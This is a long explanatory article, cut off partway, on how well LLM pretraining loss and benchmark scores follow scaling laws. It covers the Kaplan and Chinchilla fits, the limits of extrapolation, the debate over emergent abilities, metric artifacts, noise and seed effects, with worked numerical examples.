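# Do AI benchmark gains follow scaling laws? Pretraining loss and benchmark scores compared

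## What do scaling laws predict, and how reliably?

A large language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of its training data or the computation used to train it. Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on before they pay for a training run that they can usually afford only once.

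In these formulas, performance means how well the model predicts the next piece of text. AI forecasters mostly care about how a finished model will do on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge, and several stages of work separate the two measurements. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, and its parameters are adjusted towards the right answer. The result is a base model. In post-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model further on examples of the desired answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own attempts and makes the successful ones more likely. Evaluators usually test the model after post-training, recording its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. The classic scaling laws cover only pretraining, and researchers later began to chart separate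 curves for the gains from RL.

### Loss, perplexity and compute

Pretraining loss is a model's average penalty for predicting the next token in held-out text, which the developers kept out of training. A lower loss means better predictions. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for a probability of one.

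Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it gives the same information on a different scale. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that most later work uses, which is about six operations per parameter per training token. Two are for the forward pass, which makes the prediction, and four are for the backward pass, which works out the corrections. Compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can use it on a bigger model or on more text.

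### GPT-4

The best-known success of the method is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^(−b) + c, where C is training compute, to the losses of much smaller models. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys such fits, those models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal OpenAI codebase.

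OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, by applying the method to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The method failed to predict some other abilities. On a task named Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

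The record was mixed from the start, with accurate forecasts for one loss and part of one coding benchmark. The evidence is also OpenAI's account of its own forecast. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute, so nobody outside the company can refit the curve, and companies have more reason to publish forecasts that came true than ones that failed.

### The loss formula

A curve in compute alone hides the choice between a bigger model and more text. The formula that most researchers now use separates them. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to the runs of more than 400 models at DeepMind:

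L(p, d) = e + a/p^i + b/d^k

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are fitted constants. The term a/p^i is the loss added by the model's finite size, since even a perfectly trained network with p parameters predicts less well than an ideal predictor. The term b/d^k is the loss added by finite training. Both terms shrink towards zero as the model and its data grow.

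The term e, the irreducible loss, does not shrink, because no amount of training can tell a model which of several sensible next words a writer chose. It is the loss that an ideal predictor would still incur on the text, and in principle it depends only on the text and how it is split into tokens. Nobody measures it directly. Researchers infer it from where the loss curve seems to flatten, usually well beyond their largest run, and this causes much of the trouble with extrapolation.

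Hoffmann and colleagues found e = 1.69, a = 406.4, b = 410.7, i = 0.34 and k = 0.28. The exponents i and k determine how fast the reducible loss, L − e, falls with compute when the developer splits compute between p and d optimally. Minimising L while holding p × d constant gives i·a/p^i = k·b/d^k, so at the best split the two reducible terms stay in fixed proportion. The reducible loss is then proportional to compute raised to the power −ik/(i + k), which is about −0.154 with these exponents.

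For example, suppose the irreducible loss is 1.70, a model's current loss is 2.20, and the compute exponent is 0.15. The reducible loss is then 0.50, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.50 | 2.20 | 9.0 |
| 10× | 0.35 | 2.05 | 7.8 |
| 100× | 0.25 | 1.95 | 7.0 |
| 1,000× | 0.18 | 1.88 | 6.5 |

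A hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss. Successive tenfold increases lower the loss by smaller amounts, first 0.15, then 0.10, then 0.07. The formula does not predict whether a fall from 2.05 to 1.95 makes a model noticeably better at algebra.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

Researchers who call pretraining loss predictable can mean three things: that a smooth curve fits the runs they already have, that a curve fitted to small runs gives the right loss for a larger one, or that someone can state a result in advance, such as the score of next year's best model or the date a model will pass some threshold. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it, and a good fit is weak evidence for the other two.

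In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) tested how well the five-constant formula extrapolates. They used the original runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, as partially reconstructed by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) in *Chinchilla Scaling*. When they fitted the formula to all of these runs, it described the data well, including the largest runs. When they fitted it only to the low-compute runs, its predictions for the high-compute runs were worse. The largest run they held back used fifty times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

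Li and Maddison repeated the exercise on models they trained themselves, with up to two billion parameters. The Hoffmann formula stayed accurate until the target run used about twenty times the compute of the largest fitted run, and it predicted badly from a hundred times on. When the held-back runs used up to about a thousand times as much compute, its average error was eleven times larger on them than on the fitted runs. Li and Maddison's own formula, which models training step by step and accounts for batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments), fitted the small runs less closely than the Hoffmann formula but predicted the large ones much better.

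That twentyfold limit seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ten-thousandfold extrapolation. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI only had to predict the loss for its own best recipe at each level of compute, whereas the Hoffmann formula has to predict it for every combination of model size and data, including bad ones. Li and Maddison's models were also tiny by commercial standards. It is also unknown how many predictions at other companies were wrong.

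An outsider who wants to predict a model's benchmark score before its release must also guess how much compute the developer will use, turn that into a loss, and turn the loss into a score. *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares its author's pre-release forecast with the outcome. The forecast was for MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. From a predicted loss, the author derived a score of 79.4%, which would have beaten the record of 75.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the forecast correctly predicted an improvement over the old record but understated its size by more than half.

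### Where Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Pretraining loss is considered predictable, but its history is less tidy than that suggests. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that loss followed straight lines on logarithmic axes over many orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and when compute was allocated efficiently, loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05.

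Their formula for loss against compute had no irreducible term. They knew that the loss must flatten somewhere above zero but saw no sign of it in their data. Leaving out the term lowers the fitted exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* found that nearly all studies that do so get an exponent of about 0.05, a third of what the Hoffmann formula implies. Both exponents can be consistent with the same data. If a third of a model's loss is reducible and that part falls with exponent 0.15, the total falls with exponent 0.05, so the two curves look alike over a limited range of compute. They diverge as compute increases further. From a loss of 2.20, the formula without an irreducible term predicts 1.96, 1.75 and 1.56 after three successive tenfold increases in compute. The last figure is below 1.70, a loss that is unreachable in the worked case above.

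Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the data as compute to the power 0.27, while Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents close to one half. Given ten times the compute, a developer following the 2020 paper would make the model more than five times larger and use less than twice as much data, while one following the 2022 paper would multiply each by about three. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes an apparent oddity in the older advice, since in Kaplan's own fits loss responds slightly more to extra data than to extra parameters. Kaplan and colleagues still favored larger models because they reach any given loss after fewer tokens, which made size seem the better use of a fixed amount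 of compute.

Many developers followed the older advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own rule by using the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's perplexity on WikiText103, a set of Wikipedia articles, was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, or a loss of about 1.97 against 2.05. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and a slightly different tokenizer, the tool that cuts text into tokens. The different split of compute between parameters and training tokens may therefore not explain the whole improvement, although it was by far the largest change.

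Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla's MMLU score with a 2021 forecast. On average, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted that the best score by June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that figure more than a year early, using no more compute than Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their large disagreement with the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues to its training schedule. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same number of training tokens and the same schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). They then treated losses partway through training as the final losses of shorter runs. A run stopped before its learning rate has come down has a higher loss than a short run with its own schedule, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, many below 100 million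 parameters, and the relation between compute and best model size bends slightly as models grow.

The 2022 paper's estimates also diverge when extrapolated. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best split between parameters and training tokens, and the results agree within the range of the experiments. For a model of 400 million parameters, one method gives 7.7 billion tokens and another gives 9.2 billion. For a model of one trillion parameters, far outside the data, the same two methods give 26.5 trillion and 94.1 trillion. Even at Gopher's budget, their estimates of the best size ranged from 40 to about 70 billion parameters. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) refitted the formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, a different collection of web text, and got 70 billion for the same budget.

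That spread matters less to someone forecasting loss than to an engineer, because loss changes slowly around the best split. But the dispute does show that a smooth curve is not necessarily reliable. The 2020 curves were smooth, and following the advice based on them wasted a good deal of compute.

### How much tuning a law needs

Other groups later reported that scaling laws derived from small models (up to about 100 million parameters) were unreliable, and many researchers concluded that the laws hold only at large scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) traced the unreliability to hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training.

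They fitted the loss formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million for validation, and tested the formula's extrapolation on a model of 268 million, eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. At each size they tried many random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best. They then checked how the law would have differed if they had tried fewer combinations.

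With 4 combinations per scale, no law was visible, and with 16 the points were too noisy for a reliable estimate. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Other choices had less effect on whether a law appeared at all. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable curves, although lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error on the test model by 98%.

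The reason is that good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss; at 134 million, 28.1% did. A handful of tries on a tiny model will probably miss the best settings by a wide margin, and that margin varies with model size, which distorts the curve. The scaling law describes the loss of well-tuned runs, and other runs may fall far from it. Trying many more settings is practical at this scale, where the smallest models train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters.

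This restores the case for small experiments as evidence that a law exists, but it does much less to justify long-range forecasts from them, which Lourie and colleagues warn against. They drew independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes and fitted a law to each sample. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly from sample to sample.

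In the worked case, a curve with an irreducible loss of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.15 passes through losses of 2.20 and 2.05, and so does a curve with an irreducible loss of 1.50 and an exponent of 0.10. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the two curves still differ by only about 0.01, well within the noise of many experiments. After a millionfold increase, the first gives 1.76 and the second 1.67. No amount of further compute would bring the first curve down to 1.67, because its loss cannot fall below 1.70.

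Lourie and colleagues had the same problem in a real comparison of two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. When they let each design have its own irreducible loss, the design that did worse in every model they trained appeared to overtake the other at some larger size. If they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, it never did. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

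### What has to stay the same

A loss forecast assumes that the developer trains the larger model on the same mixture of data, with the same recipe (architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule) and with hyperparameters as close to their best values as those of the smaller models were. It also assumes the same rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Changing any of these can shift the curve, and developers usually change the recipe in the hope of doing so. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same compute because it was a smaller model trained on more data, which put it on a different curve.

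Two models' losses can only be compared on the same held-out text, because the irreducible part of the loss depends on the text. Computer code, legal prose and chat transcripts differ in how predictable each token is from the ones before it, so a loss of 1.2 on code and one of 2.0 on news articles don't show which model is better. Trends in loss may still carry over from one text to another. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model trained on WebText2 improved on books, Wikipedia and other web text roughly in parallel with its improvement on WebText2 itself, with a nearly constant offset.

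Changing the tokenizer also changes the loss per token, even if the model is no better or worse, because longer tokens are harder to predict and a page contains fewer of them. Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers therefore use a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they reported bits per byte on the Pile, a large public collection of texts. They still advised caution in comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, because Chinchilla had trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages.

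Training data is the most important condition for inferring a model's abilities from its loss. Drawing on earlier work, Lourie and colleagues hold that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even when they differ in size, architecture or hyperparameters. They checked this on a few simple question-answering tasks, and models with either placement of the normalisation layers followed the same trend. Loss is therefore a good guide for choosing between designs, but not for predicting capabilities, because benchmark scores follow scaling laws much less reliably than loss does. The correspondence between loss and capabilities breaks when the data changes. A company that trains its next model on better-chosen text can end up with a model that solves more problems at the same loss, which the old curve would not predict.

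## Why can a smooth fall in loss give an uneven rise in scores?

Suppose a developer keeps the data and training recipe fixed and adds only compute, so the loss falls along the fitted curve. Benchmark scores may still stay flat across several model sizes, then jump, then fluctuate. This unevenness comes partly from how evaluators score answers and seems to come partly from the models themselves.

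### Loss averages over every token

Most of the tokens in the average loss are unrelated to any given test. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a sum. If a model goes from giving the right result a probability of 0.01 to giving it 0.50, its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.7, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.004. In the worked case above, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the average by between 0.07 and 0.15, so the improvement in arithmetic would not be noticeable in the loss curve. The average can also fall because the model has become better at closing brackets or spelling surnames, with no improvement in arithmetic.

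How much this matters depends on whether the parts of the average fall together. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on one fixed mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, as Lourie and colleagues found on simpler tasks. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA and −0.804 on MMLU, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a rise in score. A single loss figure for both languages tracked the scores in each.

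Average loss can be a good proxy for loss on the tokens that matter for a benchmark, at least within one family of models, but it does not show when the two diverge. Du and colleagues note that performance on a test question unlike anything in the training text depends on how well the model generalises, which training loss does not measure.

### Every step has to be right

Arithmetic and programming problems often take several steps, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. If a task has ten independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it solves the task with probability p^10.

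| Success per step | Loss per step (−ln p) | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.90 |

Between the first two rows, the loss per step falls by 0.118 and task success rises by 24 points. Between the last two, the loss falls by only 0.041, but task success rises by 30 points. Since p is exp(−loss per step), task success is exp(−10 × loss per step), so any change in the loss is multiplied by ten in the exponent.

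Suppose the loss per step starts at 0.8 and halves with every tenfold increase in model size. Across five such models, the success rate on a single step rises from 0.45 to 0.67, 0.82, 0.90 and 0.95, which looks like steady progress. On the ten-step task, it rises from 0.0003 to 0.02, 0.14, 0.37 and 0.61. Someone who had tested only the first two models would probably conclude that this kind of model cannot do the task.

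Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this model to explain the sudden appearance of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They asked four models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they marked an answer right only if every digit was right, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero as model size increased, then rose sharply. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, the models improved gradually with size.

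Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also produced jumps on purpose. They used a family of small image classifiers that gets steadily better at recognising handwritten digits as the networks grow, but gave credit only if a classifier got a whole set of images right. With larger sets, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, which is false. Steps differ in difficulty, and errors cluster. A model that handles the first carry in a long addition will probably handle the rest, so its success on the whole sum can be well above p^10. A model that checks its work can also correct an early mistake. In practice, researchers have to estimate the exponent from data, since counting the steps in a solution gives only a rough idea of it. The loss in the table is also specific to the steps of this one task. Developers rarely publish that loss, and it need not change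 in proportion to the average loss over all text.

### The right answer has rivals

A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how this affects the link between compute and score.

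An evaluation program usually computes multiple-choice accuracy in three stages. It first takes the log of the probability that the model gives to each option's text, out of everything the model could write next. It then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Finally, it picks the option with the largest share and gives one point if that option is correct. Scaling laws describe the log probabilities from the first stage, not the accuracy that benchmark tables report.

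A multiple-choice score depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options, as well as on the probability of the correct one. If a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 and divides the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model scores a point. If one wrong option gets 0.5 instead, the model scores nothing, although its loss on the correct answer is the same. The score can even fall as the loss improves. If a larger model raises the correct option from 0.30 to 0.40 but one wrong option from 0.25 to 0.45, with the rest split evenly between the other two, the loss on the correct answer falls from 1.2 to 0.9 while the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

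Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of openly available models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The families included many model sizes or many checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), and the largest models had about 13 billion parameters. For each question, they measured the correlation between a model's result and its training compute across a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the probability was rescaled over the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

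They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). It changes gradually, whereas accuracy on a question switches between right and wrong. It did not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The same ordering of measures, from log probability at the top to accuracy at the bottom, held in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that they checked.

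Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that fluctuations on single questions do not cancel in an average over hundreds of questions, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close enough to overtake the right answer, so no matching gain elsewhere offsets the loss. They support this argument about averages with measurements on single questions, and leave open how much modelling the wrong options would improve a forecast of the total score.

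They did find that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, which might make such modelling possible. The probabilities presumably rise together because a larger model learns what sort of answer a question calls for before it learns which answer is true. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

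### Short tests are noisy

A benchmark score is an estimate of a model's true success rate from a sample of problems. If that rate is p and the test has n independent problems, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). When p is 50%, this is about 9 points on a test of 30 problems and 1.6 points on one of 1,000. A 30-problem test will rank two models with true success rates of 50% and 60% in the wrong order roughly one time in five, if their errors are independent. A plot of such scores against compute will show dips and jumps caused only by which problems happened to be on the test.

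The distortion is worse when the true score is tiny. In the ten-step example, the smallest model has a true success rate of about 0.03%, so it would most likely score exactly zero on a test of 1,000 problems. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated many more arithmetic problems for the GPT-3 models and found that every model, even the smallest, did better than chance. Accuracy fell with answer length at about the rate that the formula for independent steps predicts. The models had been improving at accuracies too low for the original tests to detect.

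Testing too few models causes a similar illusion. The GPT-3 models in that experiment included sizes of 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, with none in between. Any score that rises over that range will look like a jump on the chart, even if it would have risen smoothly across the untested sizes.

### Floors and ceilings

Scores also have limits. A model cannot score below zero on open questions, and a model that knows nothing gets about 25% on a four-option test. The upper limit is 100%, or somewhat less if the answer key contains mistakes. Near either limit, models of very different quality get almost the same score, so the score shows very little about the trend.

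Researchers often model a rising score as an S-shaped logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. The slope of that curve at a score of p is proportional to p(1−p), which is 0.25 in the middle and about 0.02 at a score of 2% or 98%. The same increase in compute therefore moves the score about 13 times less at the ends. Sampling error shrinks there too, but only by a factor of about 3.6, so placing a model on the curve as precisely at 2% as at 50% takes about 13 times as many problems. Plotting scores on the logit scale straightens the curve but does not make the placement more precise.

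Du and colleagues found that on four of their 12 benchmarks, models of every size scored at the level of guessing until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then improved as it fell further. The four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of school math word problems). On the other eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start. A forecaster who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no trend to extrapolate on MMLU, even with an accurate forecast of the loss.

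Du and colleagues combine this threshold with the usual scaling formula to calculate the model size at which a score should start to rise. The calculation needs the threshold's value, which they knew only because some of their models had crossed it. That value, 2.2, also depends on their text and tokenizer, so it can't be applied to another developer's models.

### The dispute over emergence

Researchers have debated these jumps under the name "emergence". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collected dozens of cases. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10^23.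 On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did well on the test with a similar architecture and about eight times the compute. PaLM's result contradicted both the extrapolation from earlier scores and the researchers' explanation for GPT-3's failure.

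Wei and colleagues considered early on whether the scoring caused the jumps. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. They still thought the choice of metric was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer does not consist of many steps. They also did not claim that a jump happens at a fixed scale. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. PaLM's better training data may be the reason.

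Besides the arithmetic experiments, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined the BIG-Bench cases that Wei had labelled emergent and found that more than 92% of them appeared under two metrics. One gives a point only when the output matches the target exactly, and the other, a multiple-choice metric, only when the correct option has the highest probability. They then took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice metric and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

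The 92% figure is suggestive, but its weight depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, including tasks whose scores don't jump. Their point about chance findings seems stronger. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations, and with that many, some sharp-looking curves will appear by chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo cautioned that some emergent abilities might be real. Schaeffer made a simpler claim in public, telling Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

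Du and colleagues objected to the use of the Brier score, on which lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always answers A with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% averages 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A family of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 just by spreading their probabilities more evenly. For this reason, Du and colleagues count only results below 0.75 as evidence of ability on a four-option test. They suspect that only the largest model in the published LaMDA results beat the equivalent threshold, although they had to guess how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had scaled the scores.

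They then tested their own models on MMLU and C-Eval, measuring accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score. All three measures improved beyond guessing only once the loss had fallen below the same threshold. A small test cannot explain this result, since MMLU has 14,042 questions and the sampling error of a score of 25% is about 0.4 points. Results from before the threshold did not indicate how scores would change after it. Once past the threshold, scores climbed gradually, and the sharp jumps that made emergence famous are mostly absent when scores are plotted against loss.

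A different kind of jump comes from chance in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. In one experiment, they taught small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 runs at each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score over all runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

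This would make a single-run chart misleading in either direction. A developer who trains one model at each size might get two failures and then a success, and report a sudden breakthrough. Another developer using the same recipe with different seeds might see that success two sizes earlier. Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave jumpy curves and others gave smooth ones. There was also a minimum size, though it was below the size at which most runs succeeded. No single-layer network learned to handle longer numbers, however wide it was, and when the width was fixed, successful runs first appeared at three layers.

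They checked whether the two groups came from the all-or-nothing scoring by replacing accuracy with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously. The groups remained. Something similar happened with two small language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of each to random values and trained them again on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, one group of runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they never learned the required answer format, and the other group scored 25% or more. Nearly all runs of the larger model learned the format from the same mixture. The loss on MMLU questions also split into groups, but the pretraining loss of the same runs had a smooth distribution with a single peak, because averaging over all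 tokens hid the difference that determined the score.

The evidence is limited to toy networks and deliberately damaged small models, and the MMLU split concerned the answer format more than knowledge. Nobody trains 80 copies of a frontier model, so we don't know whether the largest runs behave this way. A model that learns many skills from a vast corpus may pick up most of them whatever its random seed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

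Real jumps in single skills would not contradict the smooth loss curves. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo mention a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that language consists of many discrete skills and that larger networks learn more of them. If networks learn each skill abruptly but at a different network size, the average loss over thousands of skills still falls smoothly. Scores on a benchmark that needs three particular skills together would stay at their minimum until the network had learned all three.

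### What a better metric removes

Changing the metric helps with some of these causes and leaves others alone.

| Cause of the uneven score | Does a better metric remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averages over all tokens | No | Measuring loss on text that resembles the test |
| Every step has to be right | Largely, by giving partial credit | Estimating success per step and converting it |
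| Wrong options compete | Only a metric that ignores them does | Forecasting each option's probability |
| Few problems or few models | Partly, since graded scores carry more information per problem | Longer tests and more model sizes |
| Floor and ceiling | Sometimes | Easier and harder problems |
| Runs differ by random seed | No | Several runs at each size |

Some models that score at the floor have partial ability that the metric misses, while others show no ability on any metric tested. On long arithmetic problems, the small GPT-3 models got some digits right, which a score with partial credit showed. On MMLU, the models that Du and colleagues tested with a loss above 2.2 did no better than guessing on any of the three metrics. Their Brier scores improved over that range, but only towards the 0.75 that a model gets by giving all four options equal probability, so the improvement was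 no evidence that they could answer the questions.

A smoother metric may no longer measure what the forecaster wants to know. The log probability of the correct option follows compute closely, but it does not measure whether the model would pick that option. Token edit distance gives most of the credit to a sum with one wrong digit, though that answer is of little use to someone who needs the total. Forecasting the original score means converting the smooth metric back, which requires assumptions that the metric had avoided, such as independent steps or a fixed pattern among the wrong options. In the ten-step example, a forecast of 0.95 per step gives a task score of 60%, but if the actual figure is 0.93, the score is 48%.

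## How often do base models' benchmark scores follow a scaling law?

Converting a smooth metric back into a score requires assumptions that nobody can check in advance. A forecaster can avoid them by plotting the scores of many base models against their loss or training compute, fitting a curve, and checking whether it predicts the scores of larger models. Several groups have done this for dozens of benchmarks. Their results depend on which tasks they picked, whether they averaged scores across tasks, and how far they extrapolated.

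### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, reported the most encouraging early result. They trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text named C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They then compared each model's loss on held-out C4 text with its error rate, the share of benchmark questions it got wrong. Averaged over 17 tasks, the error rate followed this formula:

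Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants that Gadre and colleagues fitted to the data. The error rate approaches ε when the loss is very high and drops as the loss falls. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, the formula gives the chance of getting at least one token wrong, as in the ten-step example above.

Suppose ε is 0.9, k is 4 and γ is 1. The losses in the worked case (2.20, 2.05, 1.95 and 1.88) give error rates of 46%, 39%, 33% and 29%. The irreducible loss of 1.70 gives a minimum error rate of 17%. If the irreducible loss were 1.50 instead, the minimum would be about 1%. A long-range forecast of the score therefore depends heavily on the constant that is hardest to estimate.

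Gadre and colleagues made their forecasts by chaining two fits, one from compute to loss and one from loss to error. They used small training runs to predict the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute to train as all the small runs together. The table shows how far the forecasts missed, as a percentage of the true error rate. ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA are sets of science questions, LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.

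| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

HellaSwag is one of the 17 tasks, and the average forecast can be almost exactly right even when the forecast for one task is badly wrong, because misses in opposite directions cancel. The 0.05% figure was also partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model out of the fit from loss to error, the same forecast was off by 10.6%. Their fit for scores took about 1,000 GPU hours, compared with about 100 for the fit for loss.

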